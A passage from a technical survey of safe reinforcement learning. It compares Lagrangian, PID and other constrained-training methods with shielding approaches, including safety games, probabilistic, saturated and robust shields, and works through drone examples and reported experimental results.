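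CPO has performed poorly in some recent comparisons. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) found that its mean cost exceeded the limit of 25 on six of eight simulated robot tasks. They noted that CPO may need more than the 1 to 3 million steps of experience they allowed. But in *Safety Modulation*, Zhang and Guo (2025) gave it 10 million steps, and it far exceeded the limit on all six of their tasks.

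### Damping the price

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated oscillation as a control problem. The ordinary price update adds up all past violations, which engineers call integral control. A thermostat that worked this way would keep heating a warm room because the room had been cold for an hour. The paper added a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to a rising cost:

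$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}e_j+K_D\max(0,\,J_{c,k}-J_{c,k-1})\Big),\qquad e_k=J_{c,k}-d.$$

The table applies this to the costs in the first example, with $K_I$ and $K_P$ both 0.05 and no derivative term.

| Measured cost | Excess over 25 | Price, ordinary update | Price with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 1.75 | 3.50 |
| 40 | 15 | 2.50 | 3.25 |
| 10 | −15 | 1.75 | 1.00 |

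The Lagrange multiplier now starts to fall as soon as the cost does. The derivative term can also raise the multiplier before the policy breaks the limit. With $K_D=0.05$, a rise in cost from 10 to 22 adds 0.6 to the multiplier, although 22 is still allowed. In the route example, the proportional term damps the cycle, so a policy that changes its probabilities gradually can settle at the even mix.

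Stooke and colleagues reported that using PID control to adjust the Lagrange multiplier gave the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated tasks. Later results are mixed. *Sauté RL* found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. Liu and colleagues found that PID control produced a lower mean cost than the ordinary update in only 9 of 16 comparisons. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more general controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances. Its experiments show less oscillation, but only in simulation. None of these controllers guarantees that a policy stays within the limit during training, because they adjust the multiplier in response to costs that the agent has already incurred.

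### Keeping pressure on a policy that has become safe

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why Lagrangian training works poorly near the cost limit. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty on cost, drops once the policy becomes safe, so training for reward pushes the policy back out of the safe region. The networks that predict reward may also be unreliable inside the safe region, because the agent has spent little time there.

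Their method, safety-guiding policy constraint (SGPC), adds a second source of pressure that doesn't fade. It uses the cost critic $Q_c(s,a)$, a network that predicts the future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. During each policy update, the algorithm tries small random changes to the policy's action and selects the one that minimises

$$0.1\,\lVert\Delta a\rVert_1+\max\big(Q_c(s,a+\Delta a)-\hat g-d,\;0\big).$$

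The first term favours small changes, and the second penalises predicted cost above the limit. The correction $\hat g$ is the difference between the critic's average prediction and the agent's recent average cost. The candidates always include making no change. If another candidate scores better, training pulls the policy towards it with strength $\mu$. Unlike the multiplier $\lambda$, $\mu$ never falls, so the pull returns at full strength as soon as the policy leaves the predicted safe region.

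With a cost limit of 25, the two SGPC algorithms had mean costs between 0 and 15.6 on all eight tasks. The table compares the SGPC version of soft actor-critic (SAC) with SAC under an ordinary Lagrangian update.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian reward | SAC-Lagrangian cost | SAC-SGPC reward | SAC-SGPC cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,331 | 22.1 | 2,886 | 7.0 |
| Walker, speed limit | 921 | 27.1 | 2,831 | 1.5 |
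| Car reaching goals | 34.8 | 25.9 | 31.8 | 13.0 |
| Pressing buttons | 32.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 14.4 |

On the two walking tasks, SGPC improved both reward and safety. On the other two, it used about half of the permitted cost and earned about 10% less reward, so the lasting pressure to reduce cost may make some policies too cautious. Results can also depend heavily on the settings. For a hopping robot, increasing the number of candidate actions from 16 to 64 raised the mean cost from 4.0 to 41.9, while 1,024 candidates brought it down to 1.0. Each setting had only five training runs, so some of that variation may be chance.

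SGPC doesn't guarantee safety during training, because the agent still takes its original action in the environment and uses the corrected action only as a learning target.

### Staying within the limit in every episode

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the expected cost to stay within the limit for every policy the agent tries during training. This is possible only with prior knowledge, because without it nobody can tell whether even the first action is safe.

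Their algorithm starts with an approximate model of how the environment responds to actions. The model is a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. The algorithm draws $M$ possible versions of the dynamics, $f^1,\dots,f^M$, and chooses a policy that meets a stricter limit in all of them:

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta_\zeta\quad\text{for every }m.$$

With enough samples, at least one is probably within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics. The algorithm doesn't need to identify which one, because the policy is safe in all of them, and the margin $\Delta_\zeta$ covers the remaining difference. As the agent gathers data, the algorithm discards samples that don't fit it, which allows less cautious policies. It also requires each policy to visit regions where the dynamics are still uncertain, and stops when no safe policy would provide enough new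 information.

The paper proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, a known bound on the error of the initial model, and at least one policy that is safe under every version of the dynamics within that bound. Because the guarantee covers only the expected cost, the actual cost of an individual episode may still exceed the limit.

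The margin in the proof is

$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the length of the episode, $C_{\max}$ the largest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the size of the noise. For four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, a margin of 5 requires a sample that matches the true dynamics to within 0.000025 everywhere. Finding one could take an enormous number of samples. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number can be large and used 30 in their experiments. Their main experiments also used a faster sampling method that the proof doesn't cover.

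Even so, the algorithm stayed within the limit in every episode on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both. The team also tested a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres, with a limit of 15 on the energy lost in collisions. They collected 25,000 real transitions with a safe but mediocre policy, then let the car learn for 75 episodes. Its reward improved, and its mean cost over three runs stayed within the limit. The car's version of the algorithm used five neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so the safety theorem does not apply to it.

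### Scaling the reward by predicted cost

Zhang and Guo do without a multiplier and scale the reward according to the total cost they expect in the episode. If $C_t$ is the cost so far plus the critic's prediction of future cost, each reward is multiplied by

$$f(C_t)=\frac{b^d}{b^d-1}\big(1-b^{\,C_t-d}\big).$$

With $b=3$ and a limit of 25, the weight is almost exactly 1 until the expected cost nears the limit. It is 0.67 at a cost of 24, 0 at 25, −2 at 26 and −242 at 30. The agent therefore keeps nearly its full reward well within the limit and incurs a large penalty beyond it.

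Giving the reward a negative weight when the agent is over the cost limit works as intended only if rewards are positive. Many navigation tasks give a negative reward for moving away from the goal, and a negative weight makes that reward positive. An agent over the limit would then gain by moving away from the goal, whether or not that is safer. The policy also cannot observe the cost accumulated so far, so it cannot become more careful as it approaches the limit.

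The limit starts at 50 and tightens to 25 over the first 1.5 million steps, because a strict limit at the start can stop the agent from exploring enough to learn the task. This schedule deliberately allows extra violations during training. On six Safety Gym tasks, the method kept the average cost close to the limit and earned more reward than a standard Lagrangian algorithm. The method has no proven bound on violations during training.

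*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also changes the reward but adds a record of past cost to the state. Because the adjusted reward stays bounded, the paper can prove limits on both the reward lost and the constraint violation during learning.

### Finding out why training fails

If violations are rare, the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) can move in the wrong direction. Suppose a drone crashes on 5% of flights, the limit is 3%, and the algorithm updates the weight after every 10 flights. About 60% of these batches contain no crash, and each one lowers the weight although the policy is over the limit. A chart of the weight will show long declines and sudden jumps. With 1,000 flights per update, the measured crash rate would usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%, so the weight would almost always rise. Engineers can also assign a cost to near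 misses for more feedback, but the final test should still count crashes.

A poor cost critic can make an unsafe policy look safe. If the critic predicts a cost of 15 when the true cost is 30 and the limit is 25, an algorithm that relies on the critic will lower the penalty weight even though the policy exceeds the limit. Regularly comparing the critic's predictions at the start of an episode with the discounted cost that follows can reveal this error. If the critic predicts discounted cost, the limit must be discounted too. A cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps is about 2.5 with a discount factor of 0.99, so comparing the critic's output with 25 would permit about ten times the intended cost.

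If no policy can meet the limit, the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising, the reward collapses and the cost levels off above the limit. Training a policy to minimise cost alone helps check for this. If that policy also exceeds the limit, the requirement is probably infeasible, although the algorithm may have failed to find a safer policy. Some methods learn a separate multiplier for each state, which can help locate the problem. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for autonomous driving, a multiplier of zero marks a safe state, a positive one below a set threshold marks a state on the boundary, and one above the threshold marks a state where the constraint cannot be met.

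A cap on the penalty weight can produce similar symptoms, because the weight can reach the cap and stop rising while the policy is still unsafe. The right cap varies widely between tasks. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the highest tested weight that kept the average return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in a grid world and 30 for a simulated ant.

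A policy whose mean cost is below the limit can still have some episodes with very high costs. On a task where a simulated car had to reach goals, *Sauté RL* reported a mean cost of 13.7 for PID control, but a tenth of episodes had costs of 48 or more, and the worst 1% had costs of at least 83. Engineers should report high quantiles as well as the mean.

A published mean and standard deviation are sometimes enough to show that some episodes exceeded the cost limit. If every episode has a cost between 0 and $d$, with mean $m$, the standard deviation cannot exceed $\sqrt{m(d-m)}$. On one navigation task, SAC-SGPC had a mean cost of 12.6 and a standard deviation of 16.7. If every episode had stayed within the limit of 25, the standard deviation could have been at most 12.5, so some episodes must have exceeded the limit.

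## Building a shield from a known model

A shield blocks a harmful action at the moment the agent chooses it, which none of these training methods does. If engineers already have a model of the environment, they can work out in advance which actions the shield should allow in each state.

### Solving the safety game

The engineers first reduce the model to what affects safety. For a drone that carries ten parcels, leaving out the record of which ones it has delivered divides the number of states by $2^{10}=1{,}024$. If a heavy load makes the drone turn more slowly, the model must still include the load's weight. For rules about the order of events, the engineers use the product MDP, which turns every requirement into a set of unsafe states $U$.

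For an absolute guarantee, they then drop the probabilities and treat the environment as an opponent in a two-player game. The agent picks an action, and the opponent picks any outcome that the model allows. A state is dangerous if the opponent can force a violation from it whatever the agent does. An algorithm finds these states by working backwards from the unsafe ones:

$$D_0=U,\qquad D_{k+1}=D_k\cup\{s:\text{every action in }s\text{ has some outcome in }D_k\}.$$

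The computation stops when a round adds no new states, which is called a fixpoint. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if all its outcomes lie in that region. Every state in the region has at least one such action, so a drone that starts there can stay there forever. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

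For example, a fixed-wing drone that cannot hover flies east across a small map, one column per step. It can fly straight or turn south by one row. At any step, a gust may leave the drone one row further north than the chosen action would, but never beyond row 4. A building fills rows 3 and 4 of column 4. A wall runs along the southern edge, so turning south from row 1 can cause a crash. The table gives the round in which the algorithm marks each cell as dangerous.

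| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 (north) | round 3 | round 2 | round 1 | building |
| Row 3 | round 3 | round 2 | round 1 | building |
| Row 2 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Row 1 (south) | safe | safe | safe | safe |

From column 3, row 3, flying straight hits the building. Turning south should take the drone to row 2, but a gust can hold it in row 3, so the cell is dangerous. The same gust makes the two cells before it in row 3 dangerous too, and the second and third rounds add them one at a time. A fourth round finds no more dangerous cells.

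In row 2, the shield allows only turning south, because a gust during straight flight could put the drone in row 3. In row 1, it allows only straight flight. If the drone starts in row 3, no shield can give an absolute guarantee, even though a drone that keeps turning south would crash only after three consecutive gusts.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. Some common algorithms, including proximal policy optimization (PPO) and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, which makes a pre-shield easy to add. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. This works with almost any algorithm. The replacement can be the allowed action most similar to the original or, if the agent ranks its actions, the next allowed one in the ranking.

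Replacing actions can corrupt learning. Suppose the agent in row 2 proposes to fly straight, the shield makes it turn south, and the drone receives a reward of −2 because turning uses more battery. If the algorithm credits the −2 to flying straight, it learns a false value for that action and nothing about turning south. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action that the shield selected. The training record then correctly shows that the drone turned south from row 2, received −2 and arrived in row 1.

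When the reward is correctly credited to the executed action, the agent still learns nothing about the blocked action it proposed, so it may keep proposing it. This does no harm until someone removes the shield. To discourage such proposals, the designer can add a second training record that penalizes the blocked action. Algorithms like PPO need further care because they assume that the agent's own policy produced the executed action. A pre-shield avoids this problem if the policy assigns probability only to allowed actions.

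*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* discusses when a shield preserves a learning algorithm's convergence guarantees. If the shield's rules stay fixed, the shield and the environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs also converges on this one. This argument does not apply if the rules change during training.

Shields can also speed up learning. In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone had to deliver packages while avoiding buildings and a second drone, which the model treated as an opponent trying to hit it. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually earned a similar reward but only after many collisions. The hard part of the task was avoiding the other drone, which the shield did for the agent. On other tasks, a restrictive shield can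 slow learning by preventing useful exploration.

### Allowing a limited risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, kept the probabilities in the model. For each state, such a shield needs the minimal probability of a violation within $h$ steps, which assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. This probability is 1 in an unsafe state. In any other state,

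$$\beta_0(s)=0,\qquad \beta_h(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta_{h-1}(s').$$

If a gust occurs with probability 10% at each step, the drone's minimal crash probabilities are as follows.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | 2.8% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Row 3 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Row 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Row 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In column 2, row 4, the best action is to turn south. This moves the drone to row 3 with probability 0.9 and leaves it in row 4 with probability 0.1, so the risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19%.

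The shield allows an action if the minimal risk after taking it is within a limit. With a limit of 5%, the drone can now start in row 3 and turn south. From row 2 it may fly straight in columns 1 and 2, where the risk is 0.1% and 1%, but not in column 3, where it is 10%. The horizon $h$ must be long enough to reach the danger. The risk at column 2, row 4 would appear to be zero with a horizon of one step.

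A drone can obey this shield and still reach a state where no action meets the limit. In column 1, row 4, the shield allows the turn south at a risk of 2.8%. A gust can then leave the drone in column 2, row 4, where even the safest action has a risk of 19%. The shield therefore needs a fallback, such as landing or taking the safest available action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows any action whose risk is within a set margin of the lowest available risk.

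Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man and on a case study with service robots. They reported that learning needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes.

### How small risks add up

Suppose the street has four such buildings and the limit is 10%. Each time the drone reaches row 2 just before a building, it flies straight on and takes a 10% risk of crashing. The shield allows this every time, because the drone could fly without risk from then on. The chance of a crash over the whole street is $1-0.9^4\approx 34\%$.

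*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this drawback with a similar four-step example. A shield could allow the risky action only if the agent has not taken it before, but the article notes that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict an agent because of past risks that caused no harm. It instead favours the rule that ignores past risk. This is reasonable if the operator wants to limit the danger ahead at each moment, but a limit of three crashes per hundred flights covers the whole flight, so the shield has to account for earlier risks.

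A simple remedy is to give each step its own share of the total risk. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the total stays within the limit if these shares sum to no more than the limit and the backup policy meets the limit from the start. But fixed shares can rule out actions that would keep the total within the limit. If the engineers give each of the four buildings a share of 2.5%, the shield never allows the 10% risk, although taking it once would meet the requirement.

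### Why a shield cannot have both guarantees

An ideal shield would keep every agent within the limit and never interfere with an agent that already meets it. With a limit of zero, the shield from the safety game does both. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can do both in every MDP if the limit is strictly between zero and one.

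Their proof needs only a small example. After take-off, the wind carries the drone into street 1 or street 2 with equal probability. In either street, the drone can take a detour, which is safe, or a shortcut, which always ends in a crash. The probability of a crash must not exceed 0.5.

| Policy | In street 1 | In street 2 | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | detour | detour | 0 |
| B | shortcut | detour | 0.5 |
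| C | detour | shortcut | 0.5 |
| D | shortcut | shortcut | 1 |

Policies A, B and C meet the limit, and D does not. Suppose some shield guarantees safety and leaves A, B and C unchanged. If an agent arrives in street 1 and proposes the shortcut, the shield must allow it, because the agent could be following policy B. The shield must also allow the shortcut in street 2, because an agent proposing it there could be following policy C. But then an agent following policy D can take the shortcut in both streets and is certain to crash, so no such shield can exist.

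The limit depends on both streets, but each flight enters only one of them. In street 1, policies B and D have produced the same history and propose the same action, so a shield could not tell them apart even with more computing power or a better model.

Adding an earlier step extends the proof to other limits. For a limit of 0.2, this step could cause a crash with probability 0.1, lead to the two streets with probability 0.2 and otherwise end the flight safely. B and C then have a crash probability of 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, exactly the limit, and D has 0.3.

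### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose shields that each give up part of the ideal. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every path it did not take. It adds up the extra risk from each choice, weighted by the probability of getting that far along the observed path. With a limit $p$, it allows the agent's choice as long as

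$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)-\beta(s_k)\big)\le p-\beta(s_0).$$

Here $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, $d_k$ is the agent's choice at that step, which may be a random mix of actions, and $Q_{\min}$ is the minimal risk after the choice. The minimal risk $\beta$ now has no time limit. In street 1, the shortcut raises the minimal risk from 0 to 1, and the drone had a 0.5 probability of being there, so the sum is 0.5. This equals the allowance, so the shield permits the shortcut. It also permits the shortcut in street 2, so policy D runs unchanged. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it does not guarantee safety.

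The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous possible behaviour on every other path. It allows risk only after the agent has given up enough dangerous options for the whole policy to meet the limit even under that assumption. In street 1, it assumes that the agent would crash in street 2, which already uses up the limit of 0.5. It therefore blocks the shortcut in street 1, and it blocks the one in street 2 for the same reason. This shield guarantees safety, but it leaves only policy A unchanged.

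A safe shield is saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the example, one saturated shield permits the shortcut only in street 1, and another permits it only in street 2. A third lets the agent take the shortcut with a probability of up to 0.3 in street 1 and up to 0.7 in street 2. All three are safe because they divide the permitted risk between the streets in advance, but any such division rules out some safe policies.

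Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the proof gives no general way to compute one. Their practical method approaches one gradually, starting with a shield that allows only the safest actions and then going through a log of the agent's histories and choices. For each entry, it calculates the risk of the worst policy the shield would allow if that entry were added, and adds the entry only if the risk is within the limit. The order matters, because adding a useless choice early can leave too little room under the limit to add a later one.

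An online version builds the log while the agent runs. It blocks each new risky choice the first time, checks it after the episode and may allow it from the next episode onwards. It can't update the shield during an episode. If it did, it would immediately approve the shortcut for an agent in street 1, and also for an agent in street 2 starting from the same shield, which would allow policy D again.

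### What the experiments found

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on four simulated models, including two with delivery drones. The table shows the results on the smaller drone task for a greedy agent, which pursued reward without regard to safety. Without a shield, the agent's violation probability was 0.24, above the limit of 0.2.

| Shield | Guarantees the limit | Actions allowed | Violation probability | Queries per second |
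|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (safest actions only) | yes | 20.7% | 0 | 2,700 |
| Ratio rule | no | 20.7% | 0 | 2,600 |
| Difference rule | no | 100% | 0.240 | 2,600 |
| Optimistic | no | 100% | 0.242 | 1,800 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 20.7% | 0 | 2,300 |
| Built from a log | yes | 65.6% | 0.200 | 1,600 |
| Built online | yes | 53.8% | 0.160 | 700 |
| Built from a log, without memory | yes | 23.9% | 0.054 | 1,200 |

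The ratio rule, from Jansen and colleagues, blocks an action that raises the minimal risk by more than a set factor. The drone could always avoid risk, so the minimal risk was zero and any increase exceeded every factor. The rule therefore blocked all risk. The difference rule limits the size of the increase, and it blocked nothing. The optimistic shield also blocked nothing, because no single path used up the allowance, even though the paths together exceeded it. Its figure of 0.242 comes from simulation, so the difference from 0.240 is noise. With a limit of 0.01, the optimistic shield allowed a violation probability of 0.161, sixteen times the limit.

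The shield built from a log came closest to the ideal here, using the whole allowance and permitting about two-thirds of the agent's actions. The same shield without memory, which uses only the current state, permitted far fewer because it had to apply one rule to every history that led to a state. On a power-management task, however, the memoryless version was slightly more permissive (92.4% against 90.8%) because each approved choice applied to many histories at once.

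A safe shield can still interfere with an agent that doesn't need it. A timid agent on the same drone task had a violation probability of only 0.014 without a shield, yet the shield built from a log blocked 14.5% of its actions. When an agent chose actions at random, this shield allowed 72.2% of them, no more than the classical shield did, probably because such an agent rarely repeats a history.

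Even the slowest shield in the table answered 700 queries per second, including simulation time, which is fast enough for a drone that makes ten decisions per second. But the online shield slows down as episodes get longer. On the drone task, it handled 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes and 300 with 200-step episodes. The agents in these tests also had fixed policies. A learning agent keeps producing new histories, and the online shield keeps changing its rules in response, so the usual convergence argument does not apply.

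### Letting the agent divide the risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach, known as ProbShield. They add the remaining risk budget $q$, the probability of violation that the agent may still incur, to the state. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also assigns a budget $\alpha(s')$ to every state $s'$ that could follow. For a single action $a$, the assignment must meet two conditions:

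$$\alpha(s')\ge\beta(s')\quad\text{for every }s',\qquad \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\alpha(s')\le q.$$

The first condition ensures that the agent leaves enough budget for the safest possible behaviour in each state. The second prevents the average budget from rising. When the environment moves to $s'$, the agent's budget becomes $\alpha(s')$. The agent may also choose a random mix of actions, as long as the mix meets the second condition.

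These conditions guarantee safety. An unsafe state has a minimal risk of 1, so its budget must be 1. If the agent reached unsafe states with a probability above the initial budget, the average budget at that point would also exceed the initial budget. The second condition rules this out, so the probability of a violation never exceeds the initial budget.

In the two-street example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. Before take-off, it must choose a budget for each street, and the two budgets must average no more than 0.5. Budgets of 1 for street 1 and 0 for street 2 permit policy B, and the reverse permits policy C. With 0.5 for each, the agent can take the shortcut half the time in either street. Policy D needs a budget of 1 for each street, which exceeds the allowed average, so the agent can't begin it.

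The shield guarantees safety and leaves policies A, B and C available without contradicting Heck and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem covers shields that receive only the history and the agent's current choice of action. In ProbShield, the agent must also declare before take-off how much risk it will take in each street. An agent following policy B assigns a risk budget of 0 to street 2, so the shield can allow the shortcut in street 1 without inferring what the agent would have done elsewhere.

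ProbShield is harder to apply to an existing agent because it needs a policy that also outputs budgets. Heck and colleagues' shields work with any policy that supplies its action probabilities, including one that another company trained. Engineers could use the model to calculate an existing policy's risk after every possible outcome and declare those numbers as its budgets, but that would require analysing the whole policy, which a shield normally makes unnecessary.

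In return, the agent can learn which division of risk earns the most reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if the minimal risks are exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that meet the limit. In practice, the shield uses upper bounds on the minimal risks. The usual algorithm, value iteration, approaches these risks from below, so stopping it early could underestimate the risk of some states. They instead use interval iteration, which computes an upper and a lower bound and narrows the gap between them. As the upper bounds tighten, the reward approaches the best possible, if some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

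*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attaches the next budget to each action, and proves that its shield is complete up to a small tolerance. Roughly, this means that for any safe policy, the shield allows a policy close to it.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProbShield with ordinary PPO, a Lagrangian version of PPO and CPO on six tasks. ProbShield stayed within the risk limit throughout training in all six. Lagrangian PPO and CPO seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward on every task. ProbShield usually learned slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO. It was much slower on two bridge-crossing tasks, where PPO could go straight to the goal but ProbShield had to find a longer route around lava.

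The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with one ghost and a 1% limit on the risk of being caught. Even without the coins, the shield's model had more than 100,000 states. An agent could stay within the limit and still be caught during training, which lasted 500,000 steps with at most 1,000 per episode. That makes at least 500 episodes, and a 1% risk allows an average of five captures in 500.

### Tools and larger problems

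Engineers can use existing software for these calculations. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* computed its shields with Tempest, which *TEMPEST* (2021) introduced. Tempest's users had to process its output by hand and write their own code to connect it to a learning program. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TempestPy, which lets them compute risks and build shields in Python and connect them to Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments. TempestPy also adds sound algorithms for games that combine chance with opponents. Sound algorithms calculate the risk correctly even against the opponents' worst behaviour, so stopping the calculation early cannot produce a shield that is too lenient.

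State explosion remains a problem even with software. One drone on a map with 1,000 cells has 1,000 possible positions, but two drones have a million combinations of positions and three have a billion. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more. One alternative is to check only the states that the agent could reach soon. For Atari games, Giacobbe and colleagues built a shield that uses the emulator to search a limited number of steps ahead. This made the agents safer overall, but a limited search can detect a danger only after it has become unavoidable.

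Shields also become more conservative when the drone's exact state is uncertain. Calculating the best policy is then often intractable and sometimes impossible, but a shield can still allow only actions that are safe in every state the drone might be in. On the small map, rows 1 and 2 are both safe if the drone's row is known. If the position sensor can't distinguish them, flying straight is unsafe because the drone may be in row 2, and turning south is unsafe because it may be in row 1. The shield then has no action to allow, although the drone started in the winning region.

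With several agents, whether one agent's action is safe depends on what the others do. Two drones at opposite ends of a narrow passage can each enter safely if the other waits. A central shield can compare their choices and hold one back. If each drone has its own shield and they cannot communicate, the engineers must decide in advance which drone may enter, and the other has to wait even when the passage is empty.

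## Shielding when the dynamics are unknown

To compute a shield for the small map, the engineers had to know that a gust occurs on 10% of steps. Suppose they know the map and what a gust can do, but must estimate its frequency from test flights. If they record 20 steps in a cell, they have a 12% chance of seeing no gust. A shield based on the observed frequency would then treat a cell beside the building as perfectly safe.

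One simple correction adds an imaginary observation of each outcome that the engineers know is possible. Zero gusts in 20 steps then becomes 1 in 22, or 4.5%. This estimate is still less than half the true rate, and it includes no measure of its uncertainty.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

A robust MDP replaces each list of transition probabilities with a set of possible lists, $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2026, builds a shield for such a model. The agent chooses an action, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the most dangerous probabilities in the set. In any state that is not already unsafe, the minimal risk becomes

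$$\beta(s)=\min_a\;\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\beta(s').$$

The shield otherwise works like ProbShield, in which the agent assigns a risk budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets must now stay within the current budget under every probability distribution in the set.

The engineers build the sets from data. For each transition, they count how often it occurred and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. Suppose the drone is in row 2, column 2 of the small map and proposes to fly straight. Only two gusts in a row can cause a crash, so the true risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which is below the 2% the operator accepts. The table shows what the shield does if the engineers have the same amount of data for both steps.

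| Data for each step | 95% interval for a gust | Worst-case crash risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gusts in 100 trials | 4.9% to 17.6% | 3.1% | block |
| 100 gusts in 1,000 trials | 8.2% to 12.0% | 1.4% | allow |

In practice the intervals must be wider, because the stated confidence must cover all of them at once. A model with 100 states and 4 actions has up to 100 × 100 × 4 = 40,000 transitions. For an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may have only a 0.05/40,000 chance of missing the true probability. At that level, 20 steps without a gust show only that the gust probability is below 51%.

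Counting also cannot prove that a transition is impossible. The engineers must either know which transitions can occur or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$. With $p_{\min}=1\%$, they can rule out unseen outcomes once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to more than 99%. For an action that always has the same result, this takes about 1,420 samples in the 100-state model.

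If every true probability lies in its interval, every policy that obeys the shield meets the risk limit in the real environment, regardless of the amount of data. With too little data, the worst-case risk at the start exceeds the limit and the engineers cannot build the shield, which is a safe way to fail. As more data narrows the intervals, the best reward available under the shield approaches the best that any safe policy could earn.

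The 95% confidence level applies to the data collection as a whole rather than to each flight. There is up to a 5% chance that the data were misleading enough to put some true probability outside its interval. If so, every drone that uses the shield has the same fault, and the risk limit may fail for the whole fleet. The theorem also assumes that the probabilities stay the same after the engineers collect the data, so intervals estimated from calm summer flights may not be valid in winter.

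### How robust shields performed

*Robust Shielding* compared its method with a shield that uses the observed frequencies directly. It tested both on two versions each of three tasks: managing a data buffer, crossing a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. The team drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair from a simulator, which only has to model the part of the task relevant to safety. In one buffer task, modelling only that part reduced 44,440 possible observations to 2,222 states, because the amount of data in the buffer affected the reward but not safety.

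The shield based on observed frequencies often earned a high reward, but it frequently missed the safety target when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met the target whenever they could be built. They earned less reward with few samples, but came close to matching a shield that used the true probabilities as the number of samples grew.

However, the experiments are a weak test of strict limits. Four of the six tasks allowed a violation in half of all episodes, and the two strictest allowed one in 5% and 1% of episodes. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and 15 safe episodes are compatible with a violation rate as high as 18%. Pooling three training runs lowers this bound to about 6%. The support for the shield at limits of 5% and 1% therefore comes mainly from the proof.

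The sampling also requires a simulator that can start from any state. At 20,000 samples per state-action pair, the grid with 225 cells and 5 actions needs 22.5 million samples, including many from cells beside the bombs. Collecting those in the real world would destroy many robots.

### A task policy and a backup policy

RECREG, which Goodall and Belardinelli presented in October 2026, can learn about danger while the agent is running. It trains a task policy to pursue reward and, at the same time, a backup policy to minimise the probability of a violation. At step $t$, the task policy proposes an action $a$, and the shield estimates the risk of taking $a$ and following the backup policy from then on. If this risk is below the step's share of the total risk, $\epsilon_t$, the agent takes $a$. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

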